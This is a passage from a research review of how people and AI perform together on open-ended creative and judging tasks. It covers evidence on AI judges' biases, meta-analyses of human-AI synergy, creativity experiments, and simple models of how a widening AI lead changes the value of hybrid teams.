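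Before discussion, one researcher's preference between two answers to the same prompt matched that of researchers outside the discussion pair 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, preferences held with strong confidence matched 68% of the time. From the transcripts, Baig and colleagues traced 17% of the disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal, which discussion can fix. Another 23% came from different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work, and 21% from weighing importance, novelty and practicality differently.

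For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with that choice 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, the figure was 83%. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the choice 60% of the time. The other models' results ranged down to about 41% and were all consistent with guessing. These models included Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were at the frontier on general tests of AI agents, so strength on other tasks does not guarantee good judgment of these proposals.

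The gap between 60% and 77% is fairly convincing, but each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The 77% also applies only to pairs chosen because one researcher saw a clear difference. On ordinary pairs, the researchers disagreed so often that nobody could say which human or AI judge was right.

Baig and colleagues found two causes of the models' errors. Reversing the order in which a model saw two proposals changed its stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, despite instructions not to. Removing the prompt raised their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same prompt. On the 74 pairs that answered different prompts, Fable 5 was 69% accurate. If that figure comes from the same set-up as its overall 60%, it was right on only about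 a quarter of the other 18, much worse than guessing.

Biases in AI judges matter for contests, where every entry answers the same brief. An AI judge may favour the campaign that repeats the brief most closely over one that reinterprets it. Organisers can offset order bias by showing each pair of entries in both orders and averaging the results, but a bias towards literal answers is harder to correct.

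The test may also understate how well both people and models can judge. When the researchers posted *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter doubted that either people or models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers also had an advantage over the models because they could hear a colleague's objections before settling their scores.

### When human judges take the AI's advice

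Giving human judges an AI's opinion might combine the strengths of people and AI. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues studied this in *The Narrative AI Advantage?* with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. They recruited 72 experts and 156 community volunteers to decide which of 48 entries in a global health contest should advance to the next round. Some judges worked without AI. Others saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each entry, with or without its reasons.

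Judges who saw a recommendation from GPT-4 were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry. Giving reasons with the recommendation made no difference on objective criteria, which a judge can check against the facts, but on subjective criteria it made judges 12 points more likely to follow the recommendation. The recommendations swayed experts as much as volunteers, although the study counted anyone affiliated with MIT Solve as an expert, including its financial sponsors. Lane and colleagues note that GPT-4's reasons were plausible text and did not show how it had reached its recommendation.

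Open-ended work is judged largely on subjective criteria, so persuasive reasons from an AI adviser are a risk. If every judge reads the same advice, it also pulls all their scores towards one opinion, as a senior colleague who speaks first would. Suppose quality varies between entries with a variance of 1, and five judges and an AI each score every entry with independent errors that also have a variance of 1. If each judge then moves halfway towards the AI's score, the correlation between two judges' scores rises from 0.5 to about 0.83, but the error variance of the panel's average rises from 0.2 to 0.3.

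| | Error variance of one judge | Error variance of the panel's average | Correlation between two human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges score without advice | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Each moves halfway to the AI's score | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| AI counts as a sixth judge | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

The AI's advice makes each judge more accurate and makes the judges agree much more, but it makes the panel's average less accurate. The AI's error enters all five scores, so averaging can't remove it. With these figures, shared advice lowers the accuracy of the average for any panel of more than three judges. Counting the AI as one more judge improves the average, so an organiser who wants the AI's opinion should collect the human scores before any judge sees it.

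## Do hybrid teams fall short on open-ended work?

The best-known finding about hybrid teams, from a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, is that they do worse on average than their better member. In most of the experiments reviewed, people chose between fixed options, such as whether a hotel review was genuine or fake. On tasks where people had to create something, the hybrid teams scored slightly higher than either member. That lead may have been due to chance, and AI has improved a great deal since, so the answer for open-ended work depends on a smaller and more uneven set of experiments.

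### The 2024 review

A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments, giving more weight to the precise ones. Vaccaro and colleagues searched 5,126 papers for their meta-analysis and kept 74, which described 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Many experiments tested several conditions, so the meta-analysis includes 370 effect sizes.

The hybrid teams beat people alone by 0.64 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74). The table shows how they compared with their better member.

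| Results included | Synergy (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The figure for creation tasks rests on only 34 effect sizes, and its interval includes zero, so the hybrid teams may have had no real advantage. The evidence that they did better on creation tasks than on decision tasks is stronger (p = 0.006). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes a lot of routine work, such as filling in the details of a picture once its idea is settled, and that AI can do this part at least as well as people. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and then the person chose between the two decisions.

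The +0.19 calls for caution for two reasons. Vaccaro and colleagues counted any task with an open response as a creation task, which includes writing a computer program even though tests can check whether it works. The advantage may also have come from AI's weakness at the time. If people were stronger than AI on most creation tasks before mid-2023, the +0.19 could reflect the same effect as the +0.46 in the fourth row. The review had too few studies to examine task type and relative strength together.

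In the group in the last row, hybrid teams beat people alone by 0.74 and trailed the AI by 0.54, so the AI led people by about 1.28. Hybrid teams closed about 58% of that gap, which is a rough estimate of how well people used a stronger partner.

### A review that updates itself

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to do nearly all the work. The agents started with 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews, then followed citations until they had 15,495. They screened the abstracts, selected 2,403 papers for full reading and kept 420, from which they extracted 1,955 effect sizes. The system reruns on a schedule, so its figures change as journals publish new experiments.

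In the data released on 26 October 2026, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) but trailed the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). The two reviews found the same pattern, though they share almost no experiments.

There is much less evidence for the shortfall than for the gain. Only 54 of the 451 experiments had an AI-only arm, and they supplied 171 effect sizes. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out eight outlying experiments, the shortfall shrank to 0.20 but remained statistically significant. Experiments with an AI-only arm may also differ from the rest, for example because researchers add one when they expect AI to do well.

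The paper's text gives no synergy figure for creation tasks, so we can't tell from the −0.35 whether hybrid teams fall short on open-ended work. AI alone beat people alone by a wide margin on decision tasks, while the two did about equally well on creation tasks. In the 2024 data, the large losses came where AI was well ahead, so decision tasks probably account for much of the new shortfall too. The bias in the better-member baseline is also largest when the members are equally good, which would make hybrid teams look worse than they are, particularly on creation tasks.

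Synergy was higher where people and AI handled different parts of the task (p = 0.031). The 2024 review found a similar pattern, with a synergy of 0.22 for divided tasks, but from only four effect sizes. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the new result as exploratory because they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the labour may differ in other ways.

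Automation adds its own errors. As a sanity check, Vaccaro and colleagues themselves checked 30 papers at each stage. They also had a model from another company, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, check samples of 30. Its decisions matched 90% of those made at screening and 83% of those made after reading the full papers, and it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. Finding no errors in 30 papers is still consistent with an error in about 10% of all papers.

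The agents also kept only peer-reviewed papers in English, which excluded the working papers and preprints where experiments with new models appear first. Peer review also does not guarantee quality. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reports on an audit of 39 research syntheses about AI in education. All 39 favoured AI, and the audit found serious flaws that reviewers had missed. Four of the twelve reviews that supplied starting papers for AutoAnalysis covered education, although the agents went back to the original experiments instead of reusing the pooled figures.

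### Creativity experiments up to early 2025

The review by Holzner and colleagues is closer to open-ended work because it covers only creative tasks, such as writing stories and inventing products. Their search included preprints and ended on 2 May 2025. Most of the experiments used OpenAI models between GPT-3 and GPT-4o, so the results come mostly from AI that is now several generations old.

AI alone performed about as well as people alone (g = −0.05), while people with AI beat people alone by 0.27. If both figures applied to the same tasks and people, the hybrid teams would have beaten their better member by 0.27, not far from the +0.19 in the 2024 review. But most of the studies contributed to only one of the two comparisons. The people who trailed an AI slightly in one experiment may have been professional researchers, and those who gained from AI in another may have been students. Comparing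 such figures is a weak substitute for an experiment that tests people alone, AI alone and people with AI.

### Writing with ChatGPT to hand

Few experiments on open-ended work have an AI-only arm. In *Human-AI Interaction in Creative Tasks*, Atzori, Corazzini and colleagues (2026) compared people with and without AI. They asked 360 students in Venice what they would create if they could make things by thought alone, and suggested about 150 words and at most 15 minutes. They randomly gave 212 of them access to a model they call ChatGPT-4.2. Four lay judges, who knew nothing about the AI, scored each text from 1 to 10 for creativity.

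Access to AI raised the average score by about 0.4 points, an effect size of roughly 0.3. Nearly a quarter of the students with access never used it, and they scored no better than students without it. That comparison is less reliable than the main one, because the students chose whether to use the AI. Scores rose with the number of messages a student sent, up to about eight, and then fell. The average was about three messages.

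Students whose texts were closer to ChatGPT's wording also tended to score higher. ChatGPT alone might therefore have scored higher still, or the judges might have liked how the students selected and reworked its text. The experiment had no AI-only arm to distinguish these explanations, so it provides evidence of augmentation but none about synergy. The Procter & Gamble experiment also had no AI-only arm.

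### Who should lead, the person or the AI

Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, tested several ways of working together. They asked 486 British adults for a creative new use for parts of a car, such as its cameras or speakers. One arm had no AI, and the other four used GPT-4.1 in different ways:

- In the ordinary chatbot arm, people could ask whatever they liked.
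- In the suggestion arm, the AI proposed three alternatives to the person's idea, then three ways to develop it.
- In the question arm, the AI offered analogies from other fields, and after the person had chosen an idea, it asked questions about it.
- In the rewriting arm, the person wrote an idea of up to ten words, and the AI turned it into a full proposal that the person could edit.

Four people from the innovation department of a carmaker scored the ideas independently for originality and usefulness. The ICC of their average was 0.60.

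| Arm | Quality | Effect size against no AI | Variety of ideas | Feeling that the idea is one's own (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.68 | | 0.343 | 6.11 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 2.70 | 0.02 | 0.378 | 4.99 |
| Suggestions | 2.78 | 0.13 | 0.333 | 5.24 |
| Questions | 2.96 | 0.36 | 0.379 | 5.71 |
| Rewriting | 3.11 | 0.55 | 0.309 | 5.03 |

An ordinary chatbot, the kind of help most people have at work, had no detectable effect on quality. Only the question and rewriting arms clearly did better than people without AI.

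Maier and colleagues conclude that people should keep the creative lead, because the question arm improved quality without reducing variety. That conclusion is sound for a company that wants many different ideas. On quality alone, the rewriting arm did at least as well. In a sample of 20 conversations from that arm, 90% of the people accepted the AI's version without adding anything, so the arm was close to AI-only, with people contributing ten words. The rewriting arm's lead of 0.15 points over the question arm could be chance, but the results provide no evidence that more human thinking produced better ideas than the AI did almost alone.

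A second experiment asked 640 people to propose a product that British students would buy for under £40. Student raters again scored the question and rewriting arms above people without AI, by 0.49 and 0.50, and the ordinary chatbot again failed to help (−0.08). On whether they would buy the products, the students gave the question arm 2.51 on average, people without AI 2.34 and the rewriting arm 2.24. By these averages, higher quality carried over to buying intentions only for the question arm, although Maier and colleagues write that it did for both. A contest scored on intention to buy would have placed the rewriting arm below people without AI, the reverse of their order on quality.

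Kellogg Insight's *When It Comes to Creativity, AI Doesn't Always Have the Answer* (2026), which describes a classroom experiment, similarly recommends asking AI how to approach a problem instead of asking it for answers.

### A human partner or an AI partner

*Creative or Uncreative Partner* compared 68 human pairs with 72 hybrid pairs, each made up of one person and GPT-4o. The partners took turns thinking of unusual uses for objects and writing short stories. The hybrid pairs' apparent advantage came mainly from GPT-4o's longer answers. The hybrid pairs' ideas were no more original or varied than those of the human pairs, and people who worked with GPT-4o gave less creative responses than people who worked with another person. The human pairs also improved as partners over time.

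A person may thus add less to a hybrid team than she would have produced elsewhere, and the AI would have to make up for that loss before the team showed any gain. But the experiment had no AI-only arm and nobody working alone, so it cannot show whether the hybrid pairs did better than either member would have alone.

The baseline can also be a person with other tools. PsyPost's *Humans still beat AI at one key creative task, new study finds* describes a German experiment in which 202 students worked in human pairs, with ChatGPT, or with Google. The Google group lets the researchers separate the effect of AI from the effect of looking things up. The Lloyds test couldn't do this because it banned Google.

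The order in which people and AI work may also matter. In *Sequential Human-AI Collaboration Impairs Narrative Creativity in University Students*, 112 students wrote stories alone, after the AI, before it, or in parallel with it, and working in sequence made the stories less creative. But Huang and colleagues found that early access to AI helped product design teams. Such conflicts are hard to resolve because the experiments use different tasks and kinds of turn-taking. In *Two-player Alternate Uses Test*, Hemmatian, Keshmirian and colleagues (2026) offer a laboratory task that both human-AI and human-human pairs can do, partly because field studies of collaboration lack experimental control.

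### An audio-advertising contest

Studio Resonate is the in-house creative agency of the American audio company SiriusXM Media. According to The Advertising Club's *Sound Thinking*, written by the agency's Steve Keller, it had a human team, an AI team and a hybrid team answer the same brief. The teams pitched to a media agency and kept journals. A panel of creative directors and audio professionals scored their work, and an outside research company tested the advertisements.

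Buyers, experts and an outside test all assessed the same entries, so the contest could have shown whether they agreed. But Keller gives no scores and does not name the winner. He writes that AI was valuable for producing variations and testing ideas, and that the work fell short when teams handed strategic insight and judgment over to it. This is his interpretation of a contest that his own employer ran, with one team in each arm. The contest also used old AI tools, from 2023 or earlier, since Adweek's *Rise of the Machines With SXM Media’s Studio Resonate* (2023) lists a talk about the results on 5 October 2023.

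Keller also reports separate tests of voices in advertisements, in which listeners were barely better than chance at telling AI voices from human ones, yet the human voices scored 24% higher on a measure of unconscious attraction to the brand. If that result holds up, audiences can respond to a difference they cannot identify, and entries may differ in quality even when blinding succeeds.

### Why a hybrid team can do worse than its better member

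The simplest reason hybrid teams fall short is that people follow the AI when it is wrong. Macnamara (2026) describes automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system over a human expert even when the system is less accurate. This bias can also make people check less often. People sometimes make the opposite mistake, ignoring good advice because they dislike automation. Vaccaro and colleagues cite both mistakes. Either one lowers a team's score, and a team can make both on different parts of the same job.

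In open-ended work there is seldom a plainly wrong answer to follow, and over-reliance takes the form of anchoring, where people see a finished idea and stop looking for others. Maier and colleagues found that people's ideas moved closer to typical first ideas after the AI rewrote them or offered suggestions, and further away after the AI asked questions. They suspect that a fully worked-out suggestion leaves people little room to think of something else.

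Agreement with the AI can also mislead. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Life Science Network, 2026) describes an MIT team's mathematical model of how people take AI advice on decisions such as medical diagnoses. One cause of poor performance in the model is correlation neglect, which means counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a strategist has read a report that makes the odds 3 to 1 that young families are the best market for a holiday service. Her confidence should be 75%. She then asks an AI that has drawn on the same report, and it agrees. If she treats its answer as new evidence, the odds become 3 × 3 = 9 to 1. Her confidence rises to 90% although she has learned nothing new, and she becomes less likely to look for a better market.

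Poor selection matters more in creative work than in most decision tasks, because a hybrid team usually has several drafts to choose from. The Procter & Gamble employees working with AI picked their best idea less often than pairs working without it.

Working with AI also takes time and effort. In the car experiment, people rated their mental effort at about 58 out of 100 with suggestions and 57 without AI, so the suggestions didn't reduce effort, and they barely improved the ideas. Effort was much lower only in the rewriting arm, at 41. The researchers in Venice suggested spending no more than 15 minutes on the text. For students who kept to that limit, every reply they read left less time to write, which may partly explain why scores fell after about eight messages.

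### Feedback and learning

People can avoid some of these losses if they learn when to trust the AI, but most experiments give them no chance to learn this. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review. The typical experiment lasted one session, with about 30 tasks, no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only ten papers included any condition with feedback.

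| Conditions | Synergy with feedback | Synergy without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Only where the AI explained its answers | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

Neither figure in the top row is clearly different from zero, and the evidence that feedback helps overall is tentative. The evidence is stronger where the AI explained its answers, with data about 21 times as likely if feedback makes a difference as if it makes none. Berger and colleagues infer that an explanation helps only people who can find out whether the AI tends to be right. Without that check, a fluent explanation may simply persuade them, as GPT-4's reasons persuaded the judges at MIT Solve.

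None of the experiments randomly assigned who received feedback, so something else about the ten papers could explain the difference. The result with both feedback and explanations also comes from only 24 effect sizes. Still, the −0.23 roughly measures how a person and an AI perform in their first half hour together, which is too short a time to judge a team.

The lesson is hard to apply to open-ended work, where feedback is late and noisy. Someone classifying bird photographs can learn the right answer within a second. An advertising team may wait months for sales figures, which also depend on the budget and the weather. Berger and colleagues expect little learning under such conditions. An experimenter can shorten the wait by giving each hybrid team a few practice briefs and showing it a blind panel's scores after each one. The human-only teams would need the same practice.

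### What happens as AI pulls ahead

The experiments on open-ended work used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and similar or older models. These are far less capable than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which AutoAnalysis uses to read the papers. AI has also improved relative to people. In the contests run by Jaffe and Sherburn and by Hu and colleagues, AI alone matched or beat people, so the rough tie that Holzner and colleagues found is probably out of date for many tasks.

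A simple model shows what a growing lead does to synergy. Suppose a person and an AI each write one campaign, and the person submits whichever she thinks is better. The quality of each side's campaigns follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the AI's are better by L on average. If she always recognises the better one, the team beats the AI alone by

synergy = √2 × φ(L/√2) − L × Φ(−L/√2)

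where φ and Φ are again the height of the bell curve and the share of it below a given point. The table adds a person whose judgment correlates 0.5 with quality and one who picks at random. The last column is the augmentation for the person with a correlation of 0.5, meaning her team's lead over her own unaided work.

| AI's average lead (L) | Synergy, perfect judgment | Synergy, correlation of 0.5 | Synergy, random choice | Augmentation, correlation of 0.5 |
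|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.06 | −0.25 | 0.56 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | −0.10 | −0.50 | 0.90 |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | −0.26 | −1.00 | 1.74 |

When a person and an AI are equally good at making campaigns, even a person with mediocre judgment gains from choosing between their two campaigns. As the AI's lead grows, her own campaign is less often the better one, and she loses more each time she wrongly prefers it. Yet her augmentation, the hybrid team's gain over her working alone, keeps rising. A company that compares its hybrid teams only with people would see them improve every year and would not notice when they fell behind the AI.

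She could avoid the loss by taking the AI's record into account. If she knows that the AI leads by 1.0 on average, she should submit her own campaign only when it looks much better, which would happen about 8 times in 100. The team would then beat the AI by 0.03. She needs feedback to learn the size of the lead, but even then the team would gain little over the AI because she would rarely overrule it.

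In the model, people and the AI both do the whole job. Hybrid teams have better prospects if they divide it. Suppose a campaign's score is the average of its research and humour scores. People score 0 on both, and the AI scores 2.0 on research and −0.5 on humour, much as the Lloyds organisers described. AI alone gets 0.75. A team that leaves the research to the AI and the jokes to people gets 1.0, a synergy of 0.25. If the AI's research score rises to 4.0, AI alone gets 1.75 and the team gets 2.0, so the synergy is still 0.25. It disappears only when the AI scores as well as people on humour.

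A widening AI lead therefore harms teams in which the person and the AI do the same work, but a team that divides the work keeps its advantage as long as people remain better at some part that can be separated from the rest. Choosing between proposals may be one such part, at least for specialist research, since most of the models that Baig and colleagues tested were no better at it than guessing. Handing over a part also has drawbacks that this arithmetic doesn't include, for example that the people writing the jokes have to understand research they did not do.
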